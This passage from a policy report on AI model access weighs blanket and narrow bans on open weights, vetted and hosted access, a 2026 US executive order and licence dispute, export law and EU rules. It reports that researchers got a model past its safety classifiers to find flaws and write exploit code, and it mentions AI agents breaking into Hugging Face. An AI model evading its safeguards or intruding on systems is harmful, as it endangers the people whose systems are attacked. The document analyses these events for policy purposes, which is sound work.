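### A blanket ban and a narrow one

Most of the costs above depend heavily on how much a government restricts.

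| Cost | All open-weight models banned | Only the few most dangerous withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Nearly all current users of open weights pay more | Only tasks that need the newest model cost more |
| Lost control and privacy | Organisations lose the models they run themselves | Older models remain available |
| Customers lost to China | Large, at least outside the United States | Small while the best Chinese weights are below the limit |
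| Power in a few hands | Large | Smaller, but the strongest models stay with a few companies |
| Weaker defenders | Many lose private tools | Those who face the strongest attackers may lose out |

A company that would pay $1 million a year for closed models but could save 75% by using open ones would lose $750,000 a year under a blanket ban. If only a tenth of its spending is on work that needs a model above the danger threshold, a narrow rule would cost it $75,000 a year. If defenders are ready after five months and the restriction then ends, the total cost would be about $31,000.

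A narrow rule reduces concentration of power less than it reduces the other harms of restriction, because the models it withholds are the ones that would give their owners the greatest advantage. A government that adopts such a rule therefore has a particular duty to oversee those owners and to accept oversight itself.

A narrow rule can also become broad as models improve, even if its wording stays the same. In April 2026, a limit of 50% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks, would have covered Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5. By August, it would also have covered Mythos 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3. If the limit never changes, it will eventually cover models that people use for ordinary programming, and by then criminals will have equally good ones. A regulator could raise the limit once defenders have made the old level less dangerous,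 but raising it only to keep pace with new models would repeat the mistake of judging each release only against the last.

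## Choosing who gets access and who decides

Even if a rule covers only the most dangerous models, someone has to decide which models those are and who may use them before everyone else. Companies have made most of these decisions so far, but the US government made one in June 2026.

### The options from mildest to strictest

| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|
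| Test, then publish | The weights, if the model passes | Nothing about copies people already have |
| Delay | The weights, after some weeks or months | The same, but defenders have had time to prepare |
| Weights for vetted users | A copy for each approved organisation | Turn away new applicants |
| Hosted use only | Answers from the developer's servers | Filter, monitor, ban or withdraw |
| Internal use only | Nothing | Anything |

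The third and fourth options are hard to rank because they limit different things. Vetting excludes most people but gives those approved a permanent copy, while a hosted service can admit anybody without giving away the model. Copies can also leak, and a single leak turns a vetted release into an open one. LLaMA leaked within days of its release to approved researchers. If each of 50 approved organisations has an independent 1% chance a year of leaking its copy, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 40%. A developer worried about leaks can combine the two options and let only vetted people use a hosted model.

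Keeping a model inside the company limits outsiders' access the most, but it does not protect them from the company's own mistakes. One of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Whom three companies let in

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners of Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. By June these partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The partners used the model to find the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities mentioned earlier.

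Anthropic released its next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to different groups of users. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while anyone could use Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watch each exchange with Fable and block what looks like dangerous hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. As a result, someone who tricks a classifier into allowing slightly too much usually gets only harmless material.

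This margin means that honest requests get blocked too. Suppose 1,000 of every million security requests come from attackers, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 5% of the rest. It stops 990 malicious requests and 49,950 honest ones, so 98% of the requests it blocks are honest. A looser filter would block fewer honest requests but let more attackers through. Vetting eases this trade-off, because a company can give security teams it knows access to the less restricted model and keep the filter strict for strangers.

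OpenAI also gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions, but Hugging Face got that access only after OpenAI's own agents had broken into it. There was little doubt that it qualified, since it was a known company investigating an attack on itself. Vetting therefore helps in an emergency only if defenders can enrol beforehand.

Axios reported that in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile let selected security partners use it in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release. By the earlier worked example, a two-week delay avoids little harm. It was also too short for volunteers to repair most of the 2,436 flaws that Z.ai had listed. The partners may have found problems that Z.ai then fixed, but Anthropic still judged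 the published model's safeguards weak.

Companies chose their own partners in all three cases. A large firm that already does business with an AI company is easy to approve, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains important software may not know whom to ask.

### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber skills and a voluntary arrangement with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the arrangement, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners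 receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. On the afternoon of 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

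The letter did not explain the threat in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

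Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But if its tests were sound, the government had shut down a widely used product over an ability that foreigners could get from a Chinese model. Officials may have had other reasons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions that they may have feared a China-linked group would use the trick to reach Mythos, but this comes from anonymous sources.

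*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained that the ban was obstructing legitimate defensive work. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which is understandable because the government knew who would be using it.

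On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases future models, and to disclose malicious use. It had also trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the arrangement a "fragile truce".

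The episode also affected at least one other company, which announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step. Under the order of 2 June, the arrangement was supposed to be voluntary, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best models is unlikely to treat an official request as optional.

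### Is remote use an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

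The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give some factual support to concern about that risk. But the regulation concerns particular countries, so it is poorly suited to justifying limits on Canadians' access to a model.

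A bigger difficulty is that people who use Fable receive answers but not the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department held that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

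The government could reply that an AI model differs from the software in those opinions because its answers may be dangerous technology, such as a new working exploit. That is a reasonable argument for controlling some answers, but a much weaker one for requiring a licence before a Canadian lawyer can ask Fable to summarise a contract.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the government withdrew the letter, a court may never decide whether it did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the chip rule that took effect in November, largely avoids this question because it controls the chips in data centres, and moving a chip to another country is plainly an export.

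### What a ban on published weights could enforce

The January 2025 rule on weights had a firmer basis, since copying weights to another country is much closer to an ordinary export. Morrison Foerster reports that the Trump administration abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and allied countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the rule's exemption for published weights left most open-weight development uncontrolled.

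One reason for the exemption was that American export regulations generally do not cover information that anyone can freely obtain, such as a published textbook. Another was that a licensing official checks who will receive an item and what they will do with it, but a public download has no particular recipient. A developer could comply with a licence requirement only by checking everyone who wanted the file. Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

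A ban on publishing weights could also conflict with the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export rules on encryption code violated a mathematician's right to publish it, although the court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. The comparison with weights is imperfect because people can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read trillions of weights that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway. These would probably include quick decisions and access to a court.

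Even a ban that survived in court would reach some people much more easily than others.

| Target | Could the US enforce a ban? | Effect on a determined criminal |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | Yes, before publication | Loses new American weights but can use foreign ones |
| Download sites | If they operate in the United States | Finds another site |
| American companies that host models | Yes | Rents computers abroad or hides behind another customer |
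| Ordinary businesses | Mostly | None |
| Private copies | Rarely | None |

Restrictions on very large models such as Kimi K3 are most useful when they target hosting companies, because few criminals could run these models on their own chips. According to Lawfare, proposals against Chinese models have included making companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls and favors relying more on the firms that provide access.

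Requiring hosts to check their customers and watch for attacks seems better than forbidding them to offer the models. It would leave legitimate users alone and might catch some criminals, whereas a ban would send both to foreign hosts that American officials cannot supervise. Neither measure would do much about smaller models that run on a few chips.

### An American exemption and a European duty

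Officials presented the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The framework is not public, and only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the administration has not disclosed which models the framework covers, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

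Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, because developers could train their models on public test questions, and a detailed description of a dangerous skill might help attackers. But a small company that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether its next model will reach it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

The White House's voluntary framework for vetting AI models would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). At the time, open-weight models did not match the best American closed ones, and American open-weight models were further behind than Chinese ones. A voluntary American framework could not bind the Chinese models anyway, so the exemption probably made little difference at first.

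Exempting open-weight models from testing before release should still not be permanent. Nobody can recall published weights, so this testing matters even more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Exempting less capable models instead would spare nearly all the same developers, while still requiring tests of a future model as strong as Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says there is no reason to excuse their developers from reducing risks.

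The European Union's AI Act spares developers of free and open-source models some of the paperwork required of others, but not if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from intruders and report serious incidents, even if it intends to publish the weights.

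The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, recommends the same core safety measures before release for open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the code puts more emphasis on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and telling later users about the risks for open models, because developers cannot easily monitor published weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and demand that they restrict or recall a model. A recall could stop companies from selling access to published weights, but it would not remove private copies.

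Counting operations is a crude way to find dangerous models, so the threshold works better as a reason to test a model than as a measure of its danger. The example model from the discussion of chip controls needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, and a developer could give it new hacking skills without using many more. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it first has to learn what the model can do.

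### Companies or governments

Developers know their own models best because they have the training records and can see how customers use a hosted model. They can also often repair a fault within days. Governments know more about foreign intelligence services and can compare models from many companies. In June, neither side seems to have had enough of the other's information. Officials acted on a demonstration that could apparently be repeated with much weaker models, while Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the problem.

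Both also have conflicts of interest. A company may approve a good customer too readily or reject a researcher who hopes to embarrass it. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so companies that sell access to models would help decide how seriously to take those models' failures. They are well qualified to design the scale, but they should not be the only ones applying it.

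The NSA's conflict of interest is less obvious. It protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and a newly discovered flaw is useful for both. Under the June order, the government may have up to 30 days with a powerful model before outside defenders can use it. Officials could use that time to help software companies fix flaws, or they could keep some flaws secret for spying. The order also creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing flaws, and there is good reason to give an agency that doesn't spy the final say over what the clearinghouse discloses.

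The greatest danger of government control is that officials could use it arbitrarily. The Pentagon had already classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and Just Security reported speculation that the June letter was another attempt to target the company. There is no public proof of this. But the suspicion is hard to disprove when the government issues an order privately and doesn't explain its reasons, and a future administration could easily use such orders to punish a company it dislikes.

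Leaving everything to companies creates a different problem, because one careless developer can undo the others' caution. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Meta published what were then its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Only a government can require all the companies under its authority to follow the same rule. Anthropic objected to the June letter but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

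Dividing the work therefore makes sense. A legislature should set the rules, testers independent of both the developers and the spy agencies should measure what models can do, and companies should manage access day to day. Courts or an independent panel should hear complaints against any of them.

### A procedure for the most capable models

In practice, this could work as follows. The time limits are suggestions.

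1. The regulator publishes a level of ability that triggers a test in each field, such as completing exploits for a certain share of flaws the model has never seen. Every new model that might reach it gets the same test, whoever made it and however they plan to release it. The questions stay secret, but the level does not.
2. Independent testers get 30 days with the model. If the developer wants to publish the weights, they also try to remove the safeguards and add skills through fine-tuning. If they miss the deadline, the developer may offer a hosted version but may not yet publish the weights, because only the hosted version can be withdrawn.
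3. The regulator chooses the mildest option that deals with the danger the testers found. For vetted access, it publishes the criteria: a confirmed identity, a defensive or scientific purpose, and enough security to keep other people out. It reserves some places for small hospitals, volunteer maintainers and foreign researchers.
4. A developer whose release the regulator restricts, or an applicant whom a company rejects, gets written reasons and can appeal to a panel that answers within ten days. A judge can examine any secret evidence. Emergency orders expire after 14 days unless the panel renews them.
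5. Every restriction ends after four months unless the regulator justifies it again. A review starts immediately if someone publishes weights with the same dangerous ability.

Under this procedure, officials could still have acted quickly on 12 June, but they would soon have had to explain what Amazon's technique offered that Kimi K2.7 did not. Anthropic has proposed four questions that a panel could use:

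- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first question. A different jailbreak that unlocked most of Mythos's hacking skills could score high on all four questions and justify an immediate shutdown.

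The first answer changes as other tools improve. SecurityBrief UK describes an example from Anthropic: a flaw that would have been very valuable to an attacker before it was disclosed adds nothing to their abilities now that ordinary scanners and existing models can find it. Likewise, withholding a model no longer keeps its dangerous abilities from criminals once people can download an equally dangerous one. This is a reason to relax the restriction on the withheld model, but not to raise the threshold for restricting new ones.

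The reviewers also have to compare models on the particular skill that justified the restriction. A review of Mythos Preview would have been due around the end of August, when the weights of GLM-5.3 were to become public. GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but not clearly at long attacks, so the reviewers could reasonably have let many more defenders use Mythos Preview on Anthropic's servers while still forbidding Anthropic to publish the model's weights.
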